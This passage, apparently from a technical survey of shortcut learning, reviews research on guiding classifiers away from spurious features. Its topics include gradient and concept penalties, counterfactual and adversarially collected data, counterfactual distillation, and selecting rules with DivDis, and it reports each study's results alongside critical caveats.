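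This depends on people giving accurate corrections. In earlier research, people who saw a system succeed at first came to rely on it too much, which could lead them to accept bad explanations. Pesenti and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 713 participants. Each participant saw blurred photographs of faces, with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were right overall, but the share rose during the session for some participants and fell for others. The corrections were generally of satisfactory accuracy, and the order of right and wrong boxes had only small and inconsistent effects on it.

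The classifier was fictitious, so the experiments cannot show whether the corrections would have improved a model. Finding a face also takes no expertise, whereas correcting an explanation of an X-ray requires a specialist.

### Gradients that miss a shortcut

The penalty applies to the gradient only at the training examples. This is enough for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but a neural network's gradient can change sharply over a short distance. Suppose a shortcut $s$ is always $+1$ or $-1$ in training, and the network adds the following function of it to its score:

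$$g(s)=\max\big(-1,\min(1,\,10s)\big)$$

Two ReLU units are enough to compute this function. It is flat at $s=1$ and $s=-1$, so the gradient penalty is zero for every training example. But the score still falls by 2 when $s$ changes from $1$ to $-1$, so the network is still using the shortcut.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose a method called R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". It penalises the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

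$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so the shift $\xi$ changes only the features marked as irrelevant. If the gradient on those features is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing them by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. The neighbourhood has to be large enough. In the example above, a radius of 0.95 reaches the steep part of $g$, where the slope is 10, but a radius of 0.5 covers only the flat part.

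Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for most networks, so three versions approximate it. One tries random shifts and takes the worst, and another follows gradients to search for the worst shift, but both can miss the maximum. The third uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound on the gradient. This bound is always too high, and in large networks it can be too loose to be useful.

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on six datasets. Three have artificial shortcuts: Decoy MNIST, skin images with a coloured patch in the corner, and film reviews that begin with a telltale name. The other three are photographs of skin lesions in which about half the harmless cases contain a coloured patch, microscope images of plant leaves, and ImageNet photographs with masks. The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets.

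| Dataset | ERM | Right for the right reasons | Best competing method | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with added patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with added names | 0.1% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

R4 again did best on the ImageNet photographs, where the test was how much more sensitive the network was to core features than to masked ones. Overall, the paper reports about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. The table makes R4 look slightly better than it is, because the best version differs between datasets. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for R4 on the film reviews.

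Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to suppress the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the interval version's worst-group accuracy hardly changed as the share of examples with masks fell, and dropped only when none had masks. With the original gradient penalty, accuracy dropped much sooner.

Ghitu and colleagues also tested damaged masks. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most, because they then covered core features as well. Moving them also lowered accuracy, but shrinking them made little difference. An annotator who is unsure where the irrelevant region ends should therefore draw the mask too small rather than too large. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than their number.

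Another experiment raises doubts about how much masks contribute to the other methods. When the researchers kept weight decay fixed, each method that used weight decay scored about the same regardless of the number of masks. Weight decay makes a network smoother, which may explain much of the robustness that earlier researchers credited to masks. The interval version did not need weight decay on Decoy MNIST, but its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

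### Highlighted words

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied rationales for text, using an approach they call explanation regularisation. People highlight the words that justify a label, and training penalises differences between these words and the ones that most influence the model. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether short film reviews were positive, then tested it on reviews from other sources. The table shows accuracy for a version of the method that uses gradients to measure each word's influence.

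| Rationales | Short film reviews (training source) | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| For every training review | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| From general word lists | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| For a random 5% of reviews | 94.4% | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| For a selected 5% of reviews | 93.9% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 96.5% |

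Rationales made almost no difference to accuracy on the training source but improved it on the other sources, so a developer who tested only on the training source would have thought them useless. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the best version raised the score on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to 55.3.

The word lists mark terms that express positive or negative feeling, and nobody had to read the training reviews to apply them. However, most models trained with the lists did worse than the baseline on artificial sentences that tested specific skills, such as handling negation. The selected 5% were reviews in which no word strongly influenced an ordinary model.

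Some of these gains may be noise. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the baseline's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Providing rationales for a random half of the reviews gave 89.8% accuracy on long film reviews, which was lower than with rationales for a random 5%. Results also depended on how a word's influence was measured. In one configuration, a version that measured it with a separately trained model scored only 74.7% on long film reviews.

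Paid annotators took 110 seconds on average to highlight the important words in an already labelled review, compared with 141 seconds to label a new one. Joshi and colleagues estimate that 30 minutes of highlighting improved the model about as much as 24 hours of labelling. That would make 16 highlighted reviews as useful as 615 newly labelled ones, which seems unlikely to hold in general. The new labels came from different people than the original ones, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between the two groups initially held the model back.

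### Saliency maps and generalisation

If masks work by redirecting the model to the right features, models with better saliency maps should generalise better. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect enlarged hearts in images from two hospital datasets. Most of the sick patients came from one dataset in training and from the other in testing. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back.

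In the table, AUC is the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Overlap compares the most influential pixels with the mask, and is 1 if they match exactly.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
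| ActDiff (match the features of the full and scrambled images) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask (a related gradient penalty) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Scrambling the irrelevant pixels gave the best AUC for enlarged hearts, although the saliency maps were no better than with ERM. For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but performed no better than chance, while ActDiff had the highest AUC but slightly worse maps than ERM. By contrast, better maps went with better generalisation in an artificial task with a marker in the corner of each image.

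Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may not always be caused by a particular part of the image. Two hospitals' images may differ in contrast everywhere, including inside the mask. The masks for the heart task were also crude circles that only cut off the edges of the image. The researchers used small datasets with large shifts, and do not rule out a stronger relationship between saliency and generalisation in other settings. Still, a convincing saliency map is weak evidence that a model will work at another hospital.

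Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel reached a similar conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026). They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on the model's explanations increased the share of importance assigned to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using the same masks to create extra training images, such as the clothing without its background, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked less well against the tint, which a mask cannot separate from the clothing.

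Even these modest gains are optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the model's accuracy on test images without the shortcut. A developer with enough such images could train on them instead.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, also found that the gradient penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. They attribute this to gradients being an unreliable measure of what the model uses, and to the penalty sometimes pulling the parameters in the opposite direction from the ordinary loss. Their alternative switches between ordinary training steps and steps that use a mask marking the relevant part of the image. In the mask steps, the network processes the image with everything outside the mask hidden, and one layer learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the masked one.

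They tried this on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. After training on 100 drawings, the networks had to classify the heads alone. Accuracy was 81% with the new method, 62% with labels only and 61% with the gradient penalty. The drawings are very simple, but the test doesn't rely on saliency maps to measure what the networks learned.

### Concepts instead of hand-drawn masks

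Drawing masks by hand for a large dataset is expensive, so *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses other models to make them. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, proposes concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird. GroundedSAM, a model that finds objects from a written description, then locates them in the images. The method discards concepts that GroundedSAM rarely finds in images of the class.

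The resulting masks guide the fine-tuning of vision transformers, a type of image network that divides a picture into patches. Let $S$ be the patches that contain a concept, $\bar S$ the rest, and $\Phi_p$ the relevance of patch $p$ to the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss includes

$$-\frac{a}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p\;-\;\frac{b}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each term. The first rewards relevance on the concepts, and the second penalises it elsewhere. A third term keeps the model's answers close to what they were, because without it accuracy falls.

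Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. One model's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard models get wrong, and from 35.1% to 42.3% on objects in unusual positions and settings. Its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on sketches, which have little background to mislead a model. Averaged over four models, the gain on ImageNet-A was about as large for classes left out of the fine-tuning as for classes that were included.

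These gains are much larger than those Dembinsky and colleagues found, possibly because Elisha and colleagues measured relevance with a method designed for transformers instead of plain gradients. The concepts account for only a small part of the improvement. Masks of the whole object gave an accuracy of 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 41.7% on the objects in unusual settings. Removing the reward for relevance on the concepts made no difference on ImageNet-A, while removing the penalty on the rest of the image lowered accuracy by 5 points.

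The language model's choice of concepts can also introduce errors. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that concepts may lie outside the object, such as water as evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included the water would reinforce the shortcut. A person who knows where the model will be used could remove "water" from the list, which is much less work than drawing masks.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method that penalises reliance on a concept inside the network instead of on particular pixels. The method corrected the background shortcut on Waterbirds even when the background predicted every training label. An AI agent also used it to identify chest X-ray shortcuts, which the researchers then corrected. But this penalty can fail much as the gradient penalty does, because the network may start to represent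 the concept during training in a form the penalty does not measure.

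## Writing counterexamples and choosing what to label

People can also guide training by adding examples that contradict a shortcut. In the linear model used earlier to explain margins, a single counterexample brought the shortcut's weight to zero. Real networks need more counterexamples, which someone has to write, generate or pick out of unlabelled data. Training can still use ERM with the same loss function, and nobody has to measure which parts of the input the network relies on.

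### Counterfactually augmented data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit texts so that the correct label changed. An editor had to turn a negative film review into a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One reviewer wrote of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The researchers trained models on 1,707 original reviews together with an edited version of each, and called the combined set counterfactually augmented data.

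The edits weaken shortcuts because people leave irrelevant words alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "horror" appears in 80 of 1,000 negative reviews and 20 of 1,000 positive ones. Editing turns the 80 into positive reviews and the 20 into negative ones, but the word stays in all of them. The combined dataset then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so the word by itself no longer predicts the label. This applies to every word the editors leave in place, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. In the real data, a linear classifier had treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Neither word predicted the label in the combined data.

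A linear classifier trained only on original reviews was right on 80.0% of original test reviews but only 51.0% of edited ones, which is close to guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Kaushik and colleagues then compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 3,400 reviews of which half were edited. The half-edited set gave higher accuracy on reviews and posts from outside sources in 14 of 15 combinations of classifier and source. For BERT, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon products, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. On original reviews, BERT's accuracy was slightly lower with the half-edited set, at 88.5% instead of 90.2%.

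The researchers also edited pairs of sentences from SNLI, a dataset in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. A classifier that received only the second sentence should be right about a third of the time, by chance. After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, it was right 60.2% of the time, because the people who wrote the dataset had used telltale phrases. When edited pairs made up most of the training set, its accuracy fell to 44.0%. Many second sentences now appeared several times with different first sentences and different labels.

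Editing a review took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The whole study cost $10,778.

### Features that the editors did not vary

There is usually more than one way to edit an example so that its label changes. When two people edited the same film review, the words they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) illustrate why this matters with a description of a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the description. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the edits change the verb, a model can learn to compare only the verbs and ignore the numbers.

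Suppose that each text has two core features, $A$ and $B$, and a shortcut $S$, and that all three match the label in the original data. If the editors always change $A$, then $A$ matches the label in every edited text too, while $B$ and $S$ keep their old values and no longer match it. Across the combined dataset, $A$ always matches the label, and $B$ and $S$ each match it half the time, so training discourages reliance on $B$ as much as on $S$. Joshi and He proved that, for a linear model, edits that change too few of the core features can lead to a larger error than no edits at all.

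They tested this by sorting the SNLI edits into types. Each model was a copy of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT pretrained on more text) trained on 1,400 sentence pairs. The table shows accuracy on test pairs that people had edited in a particular way.

| Training data | Swapped words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
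| Edits that swap words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples edited by swapping or inserting words improved accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on the other types shown. Replacing whole phrases, a broader category of edit, did less harm. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, however, training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type tested.

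Variety therefore matters more than quantity. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but included more types of edit, accuracy rose on sentence pairs from another source. Adding more edits of the usual kinds helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, the same number of ordinary pairs gave better results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also reports that adding edited pairs improved generalisation, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones.

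Edits can even strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is a quick way to make a sentence false, so negation was more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited pairs than in the original ones. On test pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% on ordinary data.

Better pretraining also reduced the benefit of edited data. BERT scored 60.2% on the other source when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data. RoBERTa, which had better pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A model that has already learned from varied text may pick up several core features from ordinary examples, and training on narrow edits can then make it ignore some of them.

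### Adversarial data collection

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while a model answers them in real time, and they earn a bonus when the model is wrong. Other people check the labels before the examples go into the training set. Writers do not need to know the shortcut in advance, because they can find the model's weaknesses by trial and error.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write questions that would try to fool a model or to write questions without a model. Workers wrote five questions about each Wikipedia passage. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

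Training on questions that had fooled BERT improved results on other adversarial tests. On one of them, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. BERT was also tested on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, most of them not designed to fool a model. It did significantly better on nine of these after training on the ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six. On biomedical questions, for instance, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on adversarial ones.

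A likely reason is that the bonus changes what people ask about. In one sample of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary sample of the same size. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers avoided them. A model trained on these questions sees few examples of a common type. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT seems to make this worse. Training on a random selection of the adversarial workers' questions, including those that BERT had answered correctly, raised the biomedical score from 23.5% to 30.3%.

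This experiment collected data against a model that never changed. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the method works better over many rounds. Workers wrote statements about ten passages, and a model had to judge whether each statement followed from its passage. One group of workers had no model to fool, a second had a fixed model, and a third had a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. The final test used about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model.

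Training on ordinary statements gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds, training on the third group's statements led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones. Retraining removes the weaknesses that workers have already found, so they have to find new ones to earn the bonus. The third group's statements were more varied in vocabulary and grammar and contained fewer telltale phrases than the ordinary ones.

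The two results are compatible. Wallace and colleagues tested new statements about the same ten passages and showed that many rounds can cover a small domain well. Their test does not show that the model would do better on passages from elsewhere, where a single round of adversarial questions usually hurt performance. Covering a wider domain this way would also take far more writing.

### Counterexamples written by language models

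Generating the edits automatically would save people most of the work. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edit and $0.15 for checking one. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment while keeping its output close to the original text. They allowed larger changes than human editors usually make, which brought in more varied language. Training on the generated texts improved sentiment classification on both the original source and others, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

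Language models have become much more fluent since then, so writing a plausible edit is probably no longer the main difficulty. The edits still have to vary the right features, and the new labels have to be correct. A language model that always reverses a sentence's meaning by adding "not" would create the same shortcut as a person who does so. Joshi and He suggest hiding different parts of a text, having a model fill the gaps in many ways, and asking people only for the labels. The edits would then cover more features.

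The 2026 evidence is mixed and comes from other kinds of data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, human annotations did slightly better than generated ones on the same videos. SAGE made image classifiers more robust with generated pictures and without group labels.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) is a method for images in which a program makes the edits and a teacher supplies the labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe it as follows:

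1. Train a classifier by ERM, and train an image generator on the same images.
2. Use the generator to alter each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
3. Ask the teacher whether the true class has changed too.
4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training set with its original label. Otherwise discard it.
5. Fine-tune the classifier on the larger set, and repeat if necessary.

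In an idealised form, the second step looks for

$$x'=\arg\min_{z\in M}\,d(z,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y(z)\neq \hat y(x)$$

where $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer, $d$ measures the size of the change and $M$ is the set of realistic images. The last condition matters because tiny patterns of noise can also change a classifier's answer, and they would tell the teacher nothing.

Delzer and Bender give the example of a classifier trained to recognise smiles. In its training data, most smiling faces have a bold watermark in the corner and most unsmiling faces have a faint one. Given an unsmiling face, the generator may change the classifier's answer just by making the watermark bolder. The teacher says that the person is still not smiling, so the altered image joins the training set as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare in the original data.

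If the generator had changed the mouth instead, the image would show a smile with a faint or bold watermark, depending on the original. Such images mostly fall into groups that are already large, so the method discards them.

CFKD does not need group labels, and the teacher does not have to know the shortcut in advance. In earlier experiments, its developers found that, unlike group DRO, it works even if no training image contradicts the shortcut.

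### A comparison under scarce data

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts, which are closer to medical practice than the usual benchmarks. The other methods were group DRO, last-layer refitting, and two that use a concept activation vector, a direction $v$ in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. One way to find $v$ is to calculate how each feature varies with a label for the shortcut, using images from a single class.

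The projection method, P-ClArC, removes differences along this direction. If $a$ is the list of features for an image, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average for images without the shortcut, the method replaces $a$ with

$$a-v\,v^{\top}(a-z).$$

Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers cannot use it to distinguish images. RR-ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on $(\nabla_a f\cdot v)^2$, the squared rate at which the output changes along $v$. This penalty resembles the gradient penalty on masked pixels but applies to a concept inside the network.

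The study used five datasets:

- **Squares** contains artificial images of a small square. The square's brightness determines the class, and the background's brightness is the shortcut.
- **Smiling** contains the photographs with watermarks.
- **Blond** asks for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17** contains tissue slides from two hospitals. The task is to find tumours, and the shortcut is each hospital's characteristic colour.
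- **Follicles** contains microscope images of ovarian follicles. The number of cell layers determines the class, while the size of the follicle is a natural shortcut.

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the first version, 98% of the images in each class followed the shortcut, leaving two rare groups. In the second, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the images in the other class, leaving one rare group. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each rare group contained eight training images and two validation images. The Follicles dataset, with 1,507 images, kept its natural proportions.

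All the methods started from the same trained network, a small ResNet without pretraining. The table shows average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. For these results, the methods that need group labels had correct ones. The bottom row is the mean of the nine results above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer refitting |
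|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, two rare groups | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
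| Blond, one rare group | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and came second on two. It sometimes raised worst-group accuracy by a large amount, as on Smiling with one rare group, where it rose from 1.0% to 84.4%. On Camelyon17 with one rare group, however, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered slides and could not tell what had gone wrong. Judging such images takes a specialist, which limits the method in the fields where data are scarcest.

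The comparison favours CFKD in several ways. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so CFKD had information about the rare groups that the other methods lacked. The generator made four altered images for each original, so a person in the teacher's place would have had to judge about 4,000 images for most of the datasets. That is more work than labelling the shortcut in the 1,000 originals, though labelling would not have created any new examples. One of the two researchers, Sidney Bender, also helped to develop CFKD.

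Last-layer refitting was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, 32 in most cases, instead of the held-out images its developers recommend. The network already classified nearly all of these training images correctly, so their loss was close to zero and refitting changed little. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before refitting, the method came second. Its low average in the table reflects the shortage of data more than how the method would perform on a dataset like Waterbirds.

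### Tuning with two validation images

The shortage of data also made it hard to choose settings. Accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One more correct answer raises that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points. That change in the average is larger than the difference between most of the methods.

Trying many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose a poor model has a 40% chance of classifying each image from the rare group correctly, and so a 16% chance of getting both validation images right. If 20 such models make independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is $1-0.84^{20}$, or about 97%, so a developer who picks the model with the best score will probably pick one that was lucky.

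Delzer and Bender saw this in practice. On Blond with one rare group, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive because it has many settings, and small changes to them had large effects. Group DRO had only one setting to tune by hand and gave steadier results. CFKD avoided the problem by using a different measure, the share of altered images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This share rises as the classifier relies more on the same features as the teacher, and it can be calculated without group labels.

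The researchers also tried to replace the correct group labels with automatic ones. Their tool, SpRAy, makes a saliency map for each image and groups similar maps, in the hope that each cluster represents a different rule. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly after the researchers had drawn the clusters by hand. For one rare group in Smiling, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to the group belonged there. On Blond, it tended to sort photographs by background colour instead of gender. Background colour may have been a second shortcut, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

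### Choosing which new data to label

Once a model is in use, new data arrive without labels, and people can label only a small part of them. Some of the new images show familiar classes in new conditions, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, and the model should still classify these correctly. Others belong to classes it was never trained to recognise, and it should reject them.

Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, describe such data as a mixture:

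$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}}+\pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}}+\pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the training distribution, $P_{\text{covariate}}$ contains familiar classes in new conditions, and $P_{\text{semantic}}$ contains unknown classes. The shares $\pi_c$ and $\pi_s$ are unknown. A detector scores every image by how unfamiliar it looks. Labelling the most unfamiliar images would mostly turn up unknown classes, while labelling those near the boundary of the training data would use much of the budget on ordinary images. AHA searches for the score at which familiar classes in new conditions and unknown classes are equally common. The detector is least able to separate the two groups at that score, so labels there correct the most mistakes.

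Finding that score is a search problem. Ordinary binary search checks the middle of a range to see which half contains the target, then discards the other half. Here, though, the labels that guide the search are noisy. If 70% of the shifted images at some score belong to familiar classes, a single label points in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Taking the majority of 11 labels would reduce this to about 8%. AHA uses a more efficient search, which updates after each label both the next score to sample and the range in which the target probably lies. People then label equal numbers of images on either side of the score it finds, and AHA trains both the classifier and the detector on these labels.

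Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used corrupted versions of the photographs as the new conditions and images from five other collections as the unknown classes. With a few hundred human labels, accuracy on the corrupted photographs averaged 90.00%, compared with 84.95% for SCONE, an earlier method that uses the same kind of unlabelled mixture. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The detector wrongly accepted 3.54% of images from unknown classes, down from 19.33%.

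SCONE uses no human labels, so the gain of 5.05 points reflects both having labels and choosing them well. AHA also labels images from the same mixture that supplies the test conditions. AHA helps a model adapt to an environment where the model is already in use, and developers need a sample from that environment first.

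## Choosing among rules that fit the same data

A counterexample changes the training data so that the shortcut no longer fits. People can also leave the data unchanged and choose among the rules that fit, if training produces more than one. Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) trains a network to contain several rules, then uses a few new labels to choose one. Imitative generalisation, a proposal from AI safety research, searches for a written rule that fits the data and seems plausible to people.

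### Training several rules at once

When many functions fit the training data, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns only one of them, usually a simple one because of simplicity bias. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) look for several functions that fit the training data but disagree on unlabelled target data, which are often easy to collect.

If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit them. The two rules give different labels to a photograph of a cow in a desert, so a person can eliminate one of them by labelling that photograph.

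DivDis uses a network with a shared feature extractor and $N$ separate last layers, called heads. Each head $f_i$ gives its own answer $\hat y_i$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled training data, so every head has to fit them. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled target data:

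$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target inputs for which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$. Mutual information is zero if one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could give the opposite answer to another head on every target image while using the same feature. With two equally common classes, the mutual information would then be $\log 2$, as high as if the heads always agreed. In a two-class task, minimising mutual information pushes the heads towards agreeing on about half the target images.

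A head could also make the second term zero by giving the same answer for every target image. The third term prevents this by penalising the difference between the share of the head's answers in each class and an expected share $p(y)$. Developers can usually copy $p(y)$ from the training data. Each training step takes about twice as long as with ERM, because the network processes a batch of target images as well as a batch of training images.

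### Using labels to pick a head

To pick a head, Lee and colleagues rank the target images by the total disagreement between heads, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$. People label the highest-ranked images, and the head with the most correct answers becomes the final model. AHA instead selects images for labelling by how unfamiliar they look, whether or not their labels would distinguish one rule from another.

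If each label eliminates half of the remaining heads, 16 heads become 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so four labels are enough. In general, $N$ heads need $\log_2 N$ labels. This assumes that the labels contain no errors and that one head is always right. If each image instead separated a single head from the rest, finding the right head could take 15 labels for 16 heads.

The disagreement score is higher for images that split the heads more evenly. When the heads are confident, an image that divides them eight to eight produces 64 disagreeing pairs, while one that separates a single head from the rest produces 15. However, DivDis selects all its images at once, and four images that divide the heads into the same two groups of eight would still leave eight candidates.

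Strict elimination is also fragile. If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance that all four are right is only 81%, and one wrong label can eliminate the best head for good. Comparing accuracies, as DivDis does, tolerates some errors but takes more labels. Lee and colleagues proved that, with randomly chosen images, the best head wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$m=\frac{2\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

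labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. If $\Delta=0.3$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 98 labels for two heads and 144 for sixteen. Extra heads are therefore cheap, but halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of labels. The formula is a worst-case guarantee. In a test with two heads, one label was enough when DivDis chose the image, and 32 were enough when the images were random.

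A person can even choose a head without labelling anything. In that test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and saliency maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle matters can pick the second head after seeing a single image. Annotators put the same knowledge into masks, but they have to give it once per image instead of once per head.

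### Results with complete shortcuts

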